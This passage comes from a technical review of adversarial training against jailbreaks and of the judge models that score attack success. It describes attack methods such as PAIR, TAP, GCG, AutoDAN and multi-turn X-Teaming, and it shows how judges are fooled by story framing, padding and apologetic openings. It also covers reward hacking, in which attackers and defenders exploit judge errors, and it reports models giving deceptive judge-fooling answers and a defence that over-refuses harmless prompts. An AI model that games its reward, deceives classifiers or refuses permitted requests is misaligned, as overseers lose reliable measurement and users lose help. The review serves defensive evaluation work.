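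- TAP works in the same way but tries several rewrites at each step and drops the weak ones.
- AutoDAN combines and mutates existing prompts, keeping those that come closest to succeeding.
- AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies from its own attempts and looks up suitable ones for each new request.

A fifth program, GCG, uses the defender's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes a compliant answer more likely. The string is usually unreadable, and finding it requires access to the defender's weights.

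Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GCG on HarmBench's test requests with the default settings. They also had AdvGame's own attacker write ten prompts per request and counted the attack as successful if any of the ten worked. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
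| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

AdvGame's defender is clearly better than the others against PAIR and TAP. This is good evidence that its training carries over to new attackers, although PAIR and TAP do much the same thing as the attacker used in training, which is to turn a plain request into a fluent message with the same aim.

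Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC against more attack programs but gave them less compute, limiting PAIR and TAP to three rounds each. The rates below are again percentages of HarmBench requests.

| Defender | Plain request | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 25.6 | 44.4 | 63.8 | 47.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 19.4 | 31.9 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 66.9 |
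| Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC | 13.4 | 25.3 | 35.6 | 24.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 17.8 | 31.9 | 49.7 | 42.2 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam | 11.3 | 25.3 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MAGIC | 6.3 | 21.9 | 30.6 | 18.1 | 30.3 |

MAGIC improves on the original model in every column, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeds on more than half of the requests with the smaller Qwen model. The AutoDAN-Turbo figures may be noisy. Wen and colleagues also tested the Self-Eval filter, in which the original model reviews its own replies and blocks harmful ones. With this filter, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on the smaller Qwen rose from 75.0% to 89.1%. Blocking replies shouldn't help an attacker, so either the attack learned something from the blocks or results vary a lot from run to run. MAGIC's 20-point improvement on the same model is only somewhat larger than this unexplained 14-point rise.

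Testing a defender only against the attacker it trained with can make it look safer than it is. Wen and colleagues had the untrained Qwen and MAGIC's trained attacker each rewrite 600 plain harmful requests once. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 37.3% to 58.0% against the original Qwen, and from 24.7% to 31.3% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model not used in training. But against MAGIC's own defender, the trained attacker did no better than the untrained one, succeeding 9.0% of the time compared with 10.5%. This result alone would make the defender seem much safer than the TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo results suggest.

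### Retests of Self-RedTeam by other teams

Liu et al. released their Self-RedTeam Qwen models, and Paulus et al. and Wen et al. tested them. All three groups measured how well the 7-billion-parameter model resists the PAIR attack.

| Tested by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | 39% |
| Wen and colleagues | 44.4% | 31.9% | 28% |
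| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% | 17% |

All three teams found an improvement, but the two outside teams found a smaller relative improvement. Both outside teams have a competing system, so they had little reason to search for settings that favoured Self-RedTeam. The set-ups also differ in ways that are hard to identify. Liu and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues both used HarmBench's version of PAIR, but their rates for the original model differ by 14.5 points.

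In Liu and colleagues' own tests, self-play lowered AutoDAN's success rate by different amounts on different models. The rate fell from 51.8% to 45.2% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, from 55.5% to 33.6% on the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 17.0% to 10.5% on the largest.

### Unreadable strings

AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam disappears under GCG, which finds attack strings by gradient search. On Qwen, GCG succeeded on 25.3% of requests against AdvGame's defender and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam's, a difference that could easily be chance with about 320 requests. PAIR, which disguises requests in readable text, succeeded five times as often against Self-RedTeam's defender as against AdvGame's. Anything extra that AdvGame's defender learned about readable disguises did not help it against GCG's strings.

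Both defenders still did much better under GCG than the original model (61.6%), so some of the training carries over. Perhaps a defender that refuses more firmly is harder to push into an answer by any method.

Paulus and colleagues deliberately excluded unreadable attacks. Their drift penalty keeps the attacker close to ordinary text, so the attacker will almost never write a string like GCG's. They suggest that developers catch such strings with a separate filter that measures how improbable the text is. This seems reasonable for a crude attack, but Nasr and colleagues got past all four filter models they tried, and AutoDAN's readable prompts can pass a filter of this kind.

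GCG's success rate against MAGIC was lower, at 11.3% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but the attack was much weaker. Wen and colleagues ran 50 steps with a search width of 128, or about 6,400 candidates, while the usual setting is 500 steps with a width of 512, or about 256,000. GCG's prompts succeeded less often than the plain requests (13.4%), so the short search was not finding the defender's weak points. On the larger Qwen, the same short search succeeded 22.8% of the time against MAGIC.

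SmoothLLM, a defence that needs no training, did better against GCG. It makes ten copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's replies. When it was added to the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen, GCG broke 17.2% of requests. Random changes easily disrupt GCG's strings, which depend on exact tokens, but TAP's persuasive stories still work with a few typing errors. TAP broke 40.6% of requests under SmoothLLM and 30.6% under MAGIC. A developer could use both defences, since they seem to help against different attacks.

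### Training on internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the defender to answer safely despite small changes to its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The changes are chosen to push it towards a harmful answer. LAT uses no attack prompts, and in principle it could cover both readable and unreadable attacks, because both have to work through the activations. Circuit breakers also act on activations. Training alters the ones that accompany harmful text, so that a model that starts a harmful answer can't continue it coherently.

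Liu and colleagues compared both methods with Self-RedTeam on stored attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | HarmBench ASR | Disguised harmless requests answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 67.5 | 54.0 | 25.9 | 98.4 | 92.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 19.2 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 90.8 | 94.8 | 22.0 |
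| Llama-3.1-8B, LAT | 13.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 82.4 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, circuit breakers | 31.2 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 89.2 | 93.6 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 86.4 | 39.0 | 27.8 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 48.4 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LAT | 22.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 88.4 | 55.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, circuit breakers | 86.5 | 36.3 | 28.9 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 35.5 |

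LAT had the lowest attack success rates but refused far too many harmless prompts. The Llama model answered only one of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (0.4%). It also answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, which suggests that it does not refuse requests in general. XSTest's prompts are short, so the model may have learned to refuse prompts that contain alarming words and little other text. This particular version of the model could also be faulty, which would need to be ruled out before taking 0.4% as typical of LAT. Over-refusal was less extreme on Qwen but still severe.

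Liu and colleagues describe circuit breakers as having limited effect. That is true of Qwen, where they changed almost nothing. Llama with circuit breakers did better than Llama with Self-RedTeam on DAN and HarmBench, and worse on WildJailbreak. It also answered nearly as many harmless prompts and kept a better AlpacaEval score. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method depends heavily on which layers a developer modifies, which would explain the difference between the two models. It would also fit the much better DAN result that *Be Your Own Red Teamer* reports for circuit breakers on the same Qwen model.

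Results for circuit breakers also suggest that stored attacks can understate how vulnerable a defence is. The Llama version gave harmful replies to 10.5% of HarmBench's stored attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues broke the same kind of defence on every HarmBench request. The results on stored attacks therefore don't show whether LAT would resist such an attacker any better.

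### Conversations over several messages

X-Teaming spreads an attack over a conversation. One model plans a series of innocent-looking questions that lead up to the harmful request, and another carries out the plan while responding to the defender's replies. Co-training has so far made little difference to how often this attack succeeds.

Liu and colleagues tried ten attack plans for each of 50 harmful requests, with three messages per conversation. Self-play lowered the share of requests for which at least one plan worked from 88% to 62% on the smallest Qwen model, from 88% to 80% on the middle one and from 76% to 66% on the largest. A defender that fails on two-thirds of requests isn't robust in any practical sense, although Liu and colleagues present these results as strong robustness. The middle model's improvement is four requests out of 50, which could be chance.

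Wen and colleagues ran a larger version of the test, with 158 requests and ten plans for each. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, at least one attempt succeeded for 94.9% of requests against the original model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam's defender and 85.4% against MAGIC's. The success rate per attempt was 50.7% for the original model, 50.4% for Self-RedTeam and 43.0% for MAGIC. For this test, Wen and colleagues changed MAGIC's attacker instructions to let the attacker respond to the defender's earlier replies, so MAGIC's defender may have had some practice with conversations that Self-RedTeam's lacked.

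Ten attempts per request are hard for any defender to withstand. If the attempts were independent and each had a 43% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99.6% of requests. The actual figure is lower because MAGIC's defender resists some requests however the attacker approaches them. To limit broken requests to 10% with ten independent attempts, a defender would have to keep the success rate of each attempt to about 1%.

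### Prompt injections held back from training

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on injections written by GPT-Red and held back several kinds of attack for testing. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and all data from agentic coding, where the model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. Label errors make a perfect score impossible on some of the tests.

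Two further tests used scenarios from a public competition in 2025. In the first, GPT-Red wrote new attacks against GPT-5.6 and could try them out beforehand, but it succeeded less than 4% of the time. In the second, the developers replayed attacks that human competitors had written. None worked, although the grader wrongly marked one as a success.

The adaptive attacker in the first of these results was the same one that had supplied the training prompts. The second result used stored prompts that people had written to attack earlier models. GPT-Red finds more working attacks in these scenarios than the human competitors did, so automated attackers may have improved since Nasr and colleagues found that people did better. Its developers add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. A new competition in which people attack GPT-5.6 itself would provide stronger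 evidence.

### How the training sets the limits

Co-trained defenders do best against the kind of text their attackers could write. In Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC, the attackers mainly rewrite a single request fluently in one message. All three systems made their Qwen defenders harder for new attackers of this kind to break. AdvGame's defenders did best, keeping the success rates of PAIR and TAP below 13%. Training in all three systems mostly did not cover longer conversations or gradient-based strings. Resisting injections hidden in web pages or files is a separate task that needs its own training.

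Developers can widen the range of attacks used in training. GPT-Red's training includes images with hidden instructions and conversations that span several messages, and a developer could add GCG's strings to co-training as a fixed supplement. But each addition has its own limits. In each injection task, GPT-Red is allowed to change only a single tool response or a small set of files, so its defenders get no practice against an attacker who spreads instructions across several sources, each harmless on its own.

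## How often judges agree with people

Nearly every success rate in the comparisons above depends on a judge model. Developers usually test a judge against human ratings before releasing it, and agreement tends to be high. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges do little better than chance on replies to adversarial attacks, though this finding depends heavily on which replies people labelled.

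### An audit with 6,642 human labels

The auditors drew 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set. They put them to four open models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B) with five attacks. Two were GCG and PAIR, the programs that also tested the co-trained defenders. The other three were new here:

- Direct prompting sends the plain request many times.
- GCG-REINFORCE adds a judge's score to GCG's search for attack strings.
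- Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 versions of a request with random changes to the characters, and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

Most replies to such attacks are refusals, and reading them all would have used up the labelling budget. The auditors therefore ran the replies through a judge called StrongREJECT, and people labelled only replies that it flagged as harmful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) introduced this judge because earlier ones rated jailbreaks as much more successful than people did. At the time, it agreed with people better than any other automated judge.

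People rated each flagged reply from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the auditors counted 3 and above as harmful. The auditors labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. As in HarmBench, a reply counts as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its answer would not work. Partial help surrounded by warnings also counts.

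In the version dated 17 March 2026, the counts and percentages contradict each other. The auditors report 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The counts are probably right, because the auditors also write that replies become rarer as the rating rises from 1 to 5. If so, people judged nearly four out of five of the replies StrongREJECT flagged to be harmless.

The auditors then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. For each pairing of attack and model they used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, 2,746 in all, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy varied with three things:

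- **The attack and the model together.** HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama's replies to direct prompting, and on 58% of the larger Gemma's replies to the same attack.
- **The model's size.** Replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge.
- **The request.** Keeping only the 41 requests that judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%, from a starting figure that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

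Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama's replies, the chance that a random harmful reply scored higher than a random harmless one ranged from 48% under GCG-REINFORCE to 64% under GCG. Combining judges didn't help much either, because they make the same mistakes. Three judges were right on 51–59% of replies overall but only 17–30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been about the same on both sets.

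The "coin flip" result describes only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. A judge identical to StrongREJECT would flag all of them and score 50% on a balanced set, however good it was at recognising refusals. If StrongREJECT flagged 100 of 1,000 replies, 22 of those 100 were harmful, and the other 900 replies were all harmless, the identical judge would be right on 922 of the 1,000. So a judge can often agree with people in ordinary tests and still score near chance on this one. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), HarmBench's classifier and LlamaGuard 3 matched human labels on 83% and 92% of 100 examples that had not gone through such a filter.

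The audit also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, and it covers no model trained against attacks. The auditors expect some defences to make judging even harder. For example, judges may misread the incoherent text that circuit breakers produce.

### Harmless text that judges call harmful

The simplest judges look for stock refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored eight attacks on three small models with this phrase test and with two better judges. One attack, which translates requests into languages that are rare in training data, succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases by the phrase test, 62.7% by a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% by Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into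 English.

Neither of the better judges was always stricter than the other. For an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, the classifier counted none of the attempts as successful, while Qwen3-30B counted 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so it's unclear which judge was wrong when the two disagreed.

Human graders for *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found clear false alarms by HarmBench's classifier. Some of the flagged replies only asked what the user wanted, which Gemini models did often. Others described an image or transcribed a recording instead of answering, or told a story with no usable information. The false-alarm rate differed between models, so a model may look less safe because of its conversational habits.

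A judge seems more likely to wrongly flag AdvGame's redirections than MAGIC's flat refusals, which could affect comparisons between co-trained defenders.

### Harmful text that judges miss

Eiras and colleagues tested how easily changing the presentation of a reply hides harm. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies with human labels and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. People who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels gave the same label at least 99% of the time. In another test, Eiras and colleagues left each reply unchanged and put harmless text before and after it.

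| Judge | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Missed when told as a story | Missed with harmless text around them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 22 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 10 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| WildGuard | 12 | 2 | 12 | 100 |

With 50 harmful replies, each one accounts for two percentage points, so WildGuard's increase under the story style is only five replies. The HarmBench classifier's increase is twelve, which is harder to attribute to chance. The classifier handled the surrounding text in this test, but a long enough harmless passage after the reply raised its miss rate to 94%.

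The judge WildGuard supplied Self-RedTeam's rewards. The story style matters most here because attackers trained against unchanging defenders came to disguise their requests as stories. If such prompts draw story-like replies, judges may miss harm most often on the attacks that training produces most often.

Judges that compare two replies have a similar weakness. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in 2025 that an apologetic opening alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. AdvGame relies on such comparisons but uses a different judge, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

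### Compliant answers that would not work

A judge can be right that the defender complied and still overstate the danger, because the answer may be wrong. Few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by teaching models to refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. If $B$ is the original model's accuracy and $U$ the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, the tax is

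$$\frac{B - U}{B}.$$

PAIR cut Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on school mathematics by as much as 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. An attack that countermanded the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, which shows that the model still had the ability. Larger models did not lose less accuracy, and an attack's success rate was a poor predictor of how much it reduced accuracy.

Some of the loss under PAIR may come from rewrites that garble the question, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nikolić and colleagues told TAP's attacker not to change the core of each question, and TAP still cut accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems by more than 40%. The loss was smaller for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they tested on mathematics questions reworded to sound sinister, so that its existing safety training made it refuse. PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of the time, and its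 accuracy fell by up to 26%.

The attackers in Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC also work by rewriting requests, so their successes probably include many answers of poor quality. StrongREJECT's scoring shows why a judge may not notice. As Nguyen and colleagues set it out, the score is

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the reply is. A detailed, confident and completely wrong answer gets the top score of 1. Souly and colleagues themselves found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, but a judge has to know the subject to detect this in a single reply.

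Some wrong answers may be deliberate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes 2025 work by Panfilov and colleagues, who found models giving deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool safety classifiers. A judge would count such a reply as a failure of the defender, and the audit's human labelers probably would too, since their labels record apparent compliance. Training on the judge's score would then discourage replies that do little damage, though a developer might have other reasons to discourage a model from deceiving its users.

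Correctness doesn't matter for every request. With a harassing letter, the text itself does the harm, and nothing in it has to work.

### Severity and what users can already find

Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests, including one for a letter defaming a company and one for instructions to poison a water supply. Each request counts for 2% of the attack success rate (ASR), so a defender that fails only on the letter gets the same ASR as one that fails only on the poison. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting severity separately from compliance, along with how likely it is that anyone would carry out the harmful act.

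Rewards in co-training also depend little on severity. In MAGIC, the defender receives the same penalty for every reply that the judge labels harmful. AdvGRPO's attack score includes a rating of the content's harmfulness, but the rating has limited effect. A fully relevant and detailed reply gets an attack score of 0.65 if its harm rating is 3 out of 10, and 1.0 if the rating is 10. The defender's penalty is therefore only about one and a half times as large for the far worse reply.

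The damage also depends on what the user could have done without the model. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an internet search would have given the same help. A judge given only a request and a reply cannot measure this.

Adding the missing context to the judge's instructions may do little to change its verdicts. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. A developer who changes the instructions would therefore have to check the new verdicts against human labels.

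### Correcting a success rate for judge errors

The auditors behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* correct for false alarms by multiplying the ASR by judge precision, the share of flagged replies that people also call harmful. Suppose one attack has an ASR of 80% and a precision of 25%, and another has an ASR of 50% and a precision of 60%. The corrected rates are

$$0.80 \times 0.25 = 20\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.50 \times 0.60 = 30\%,$$

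so the weaker-looking attack is really the stronger. The auditors found a reversal like this. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks and the lowest corrected one.

This correction removes false alarms but leaves out harmful replies that the judge missed. To include them, one divides the corrected rate by the catch rate, the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. If the judge in the second example catches 75% of harmful replies, the true rate is 30% / 0.75 = 40%.

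Precision measured in one study also can't simply be reused in another. Let $h$ be the share of replies that are harmful, $t$ the judge's catch rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate on harmless replies. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t h}{t h + f(1-h)}.$$

A judge with $t = 95\%$ and $f = 1\%$ has a precision of about 98% if 30% of replies are harmful. If 0.3% are harmful, its precision is about 22%, even though it is then right on 99% of all replies. A similar effect could explain why StrongREJECT agreed well with people in ordinary tests but poorly in the audit, where some attacks made thousands of attempts per request. The audit's 22% does not apply to an untrained model that gives harmful replies to most prompts.

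As training makes a defender's harmful replies rarer, a larger share of the replies the judge flags are false alarms, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. AdvGame's attack success rate of 4.7% on HarmBench's stored attacks could be mostly real failures or mostly false alarms, and people would have to read the flagged replies to find out.

When comparing learned and fixed attackers, the main concern is whether the judge makes the same errors on both defenders. Nguyen and colleagues show that the measured ASR is $t h + f(1-h)$, where $h$ is the share of answers that are harmful, $t$ is the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. If $t = 90\%$ and $f = 2\%$ for both, defenders that are harmful 20% and 10% of the time get ASRs of 19.6% and 10.8%, so the judge slightly understates the gap but ranks them correctly. Suppose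 instead that both defenders are harmful 20% of the time, but the second gives its harmful answers in a style that the judge catches only 60% of the time. The second then gets an ASR of 13.6% and looks six points safer than the first, although they are equally harmful. None of the co-training experiments described earlier reports the judge's error rates against human labels separately for the two arms, so an effect of this size could have gone unnoticed in any of them.

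### False successes from repeated attempts

When one success in several attempts is enough to count a request as broken, each attempt is also another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless reply with probability $f$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-f)^K.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts per request, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$, so a defender that never gave a harmful reply would appear to fail on nearly two-thirds of requests. With 10,000 attempts, the most that Best-of-N makes in the audit, the same defender would appear to fail on almost all of them.

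Real mistakes are not independent. If the judge always misreads the same style of reply to the same request, repeating the request adds few new errors, and the false-success rate could stay much closer to 0.1%. The formula shows how large the problem could get, but a developer would need human labels to measure it in a particular test.

A judge's false alarms can also matter with fewer attempts. When AdvGame's attacker made ten attempts per request, it broke 11.3% of requests against AdvGame's Qwen defender. A judge with independent errors and a false-alarm rate of 1.2% would produce the same result even if none of the replies were harmful. AdvGame used HarmBench's default judge, and Eiras and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 22% for HarmBench's classifier on their 50 harmless replies. The rate on AdvGame's replies must have been far lower, or the measured attack success rate would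 have been much higher. Perhaps most of the replies were plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

Repeated attempts also expose real failures. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, with no disguise. After one try, no request had succeeded according to any of their judges. After 100 tries, 100% had succeeded according to the phrase test, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the replies and informally estimated the figure at about 42%, which suggests that most of the successes Qwen3-30B found were real.

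One remedy is to keep sampling after the first flagged reply. If 22% of flagged replies are really harmful, and again assuming independence, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is $1 - 0.78^5 \approx 71\%$. The auditors therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request. Having a person read the flagged replies for each request until they find a harmful one would take even less effort.

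### One untrained model, four sets of scores

Four of the co-training papers tested Qwen2.5-7B, without further training, on the same benchmarks, so differences between the scores come from how each team tested it. The figures are percentages.

| Tested by | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | HarmBench ASR | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 82.4 |
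| Wen and colleagues | 70.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 | 94.0 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9 | 39.3 | 18.8 | 95.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4 | 39.0 | 27.8 | 94.8 |

The WildJailbreak scores fall into two groups about 16 points apart, and the choice of judge is a likely reason. Paulus and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Bullwinkel and colleagues all used or adapted an evaluation suite from Ai2, a research institute. Paulus and colleagues replaced its judge with GPT-4o, which they asked about harmfulness instead of refusal, and Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the classifier recommended for each benchmark and got the highest score of the three.

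A stricter judge can't fully explain the difference, because Bullwinkel and colleagues also have the lowest score on HarmBench. Teams may sample replies differently, and they may have combined HarmBench's plain and disguised prompts in different ways. DAN scores look consistent across these four papers, but La Malfa and colleagues reported 61.3% for an untrained Qwen of the same size, and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* reported 92.4% for the same model. No fixed adjustment would make all these figures comparable.

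Relative changes within a paper are somewhat more consistent across papers. On WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam's training cut this model's ASR by 44% (38 points) in Liu and colleagues' test, 41% (28.5 points) in Paulus and colleagues' and 37% (26 points) in Wen and colleagues'. But the relative reduction was only 19% in La Malfa and colleagues' test, so relative changes aren't dependable either.

The differences become misleading when one table mixes scores from two teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the untrained model and their own defenders, but took the scores for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues. In their table, Self-RedTeam appears to barely help on HarmBench, lowering the rate from 18.8% to 16.8%. But Paulus and colleagues measured a rate of 31.6% for the untrained model, so in their own tests Self-RedTeam cut the rate nearly in half.

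The over-refusal scores have the same problem. In the mixed table, the untrained model and the AdvGRPO defender trained with the smaller attacker both answer 95.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while Self-RedTeam answers 82.8% and AdvGame 81.2%. Bullwinkel and colleagues present AdvGRPO's higher score as an advantage of their method. But Paulus and colleagues had measured the untrained model at 82.4%, so in their tests Self-RedTeam and AdvGame changed the rate by about one point or less. The two teams' scores for the untrained model differ by about 13 points, which accounts for most of AdvGRPO's apparent lead of 13 to 14 points.

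## What training on the judge's score produces

A judge that measures a defender accurately may still be a poor source of rewards. In a test, the defender gives its usual replies, so a rare kind of reply that fools the judge hardly affects the result. But training makes replies that score well more likely, including that rare kind.

### How training multiplies a judge's mistakes

The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect, and Paulus and colleagues restate a standard formula for the limit. If training continued until it could raise the penalised reward no further, the defender would give reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

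$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $R$ the reward, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a judge grades replies from 0 to 1 and gives a plain refusal 0.4. One reply in 10,000 is a harmful answer that the judge mistakes for excellent safe advice and grades 1.0. A tester who samples 1,000 replies has about a 10% chance of seeing one. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, full training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e^{0.6/0.1} \approx 403$, so its share rises from 0.01% to about 4%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value AdvGRPO uses for its defender, the share reaches about 94%. MAGIC sets the penalty to zero, so this limit on the share doesn't apply to it.

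Real runs stop well short of this optimum, and a defender can learn only from replies it samples. But a run that samples 40,000 replies to such requests would include this one about four times. If the reply appears in a group of four with three refusals, GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would give a reply that deserved its grade.

Attackers can exploit the judge too. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacker whose reward was the probability that a judge assigned to "yes". Text that merely convinced the judge would therefore have received as much reward as a working injection. In the invented game in the section on equilibrium proofs, the attacker likewise got the same reward for a false alarm as for a real success.

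### Attackers that change the request

Self-RedTeam provides the clearest measured case. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, the share of rewrites that kept the seed's class, harmful or harmless, fell to about 60%. The training data is half harmful and half harmless. If the attacker's seeds had the same balance, an attacker that ignored the seed and always wrote something harmful would keep the class 50% of the time, which is close to the measured result.

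Even that figure probably overstates faithfulness, because the check covers only the class. The same attacker repeatedly wrote prompts about disinformation campaigns from seeds on different subjects, and those prompts pass the check whenever the seed was harmful.

The reward can make it profitable to turn a harmless seed into a harmful request. MAGIC has no faithfulness term, and its published reward values give the attacker these amounts on a harmless seed, before the format reward:

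| Rewritten prompt | Defender's reply | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Still harmless | Safe answer | −1.5 |
| Still harmless | Refusal | −0.5 |
| Now harmful | Refusal | −0.5 |
| Now harmful | Harmful answer | +0.5 |

The designers want the attacker to provoke over-refusals, as in the second row. But an attacker that makes the request harmful gets the same reward if the defender refuses and one point more if it complies. Wen and colleagues instruct the attacker to keep harmless prompts harmless, but in the same instructions they also ask it to trick the model into a harmful response. MAGIC's defender still answered 96.8% of disguised harmless requests, so this incentive can't have done much damage in that run.

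The other three systems all have a faithfulness check, but AdvGRPO's check affects only the prompt score. The attack score is separate and has twice the weight, so an attacker whose prompt drifted from the original request could lose the whole prompt score and still gain overall if the reply satisfied that request.

AdvGame has the strictest check and also defines faithfulness more exactly in its instructions to the attacker. If the seed is harmful, any answer to the rewritten prompt must also answer the seed, which prevents the attacker from switching to something milder. If the seed is harmless, any answer to the seed must also answer the rewritten prompt, so the attacker can't add a harmful request.

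A language model still has to apply these definitions, which is hard in borderline cases. For example, Paulus and colleagues present one attack, a request for anonymised medical records for a study of people who have stopped smoking, as a disguised harmful request. Medical researchers legitimately make requests like this, and the defender sensibly explained how to apply for access and ethics approval. If a judge treats such a prompt as harmful, the defender learns to withhold help from people who should get it.

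None of the three teams reports a run that removes only the faithfulness check, so the check's effect on the finished defender is unknown. The opponent does appear to matter, based on Self-RedTeam's figures. Liu and colleagues contrast the drop to 60% with self-play, in which the defender adapts.

### Attackers that write the answer themselves

An attacker can also put the harmful answer into its own prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a common failure in multi-turn training. They don't explain why it is rewarded, but the reason may be that the attack score rates the defender's reply for relevance, harm and detail, regardless of where the content came from. If the attacker supplies a set of instructions and the defender tidies them up, the reply can score highly even though the defender has added little.

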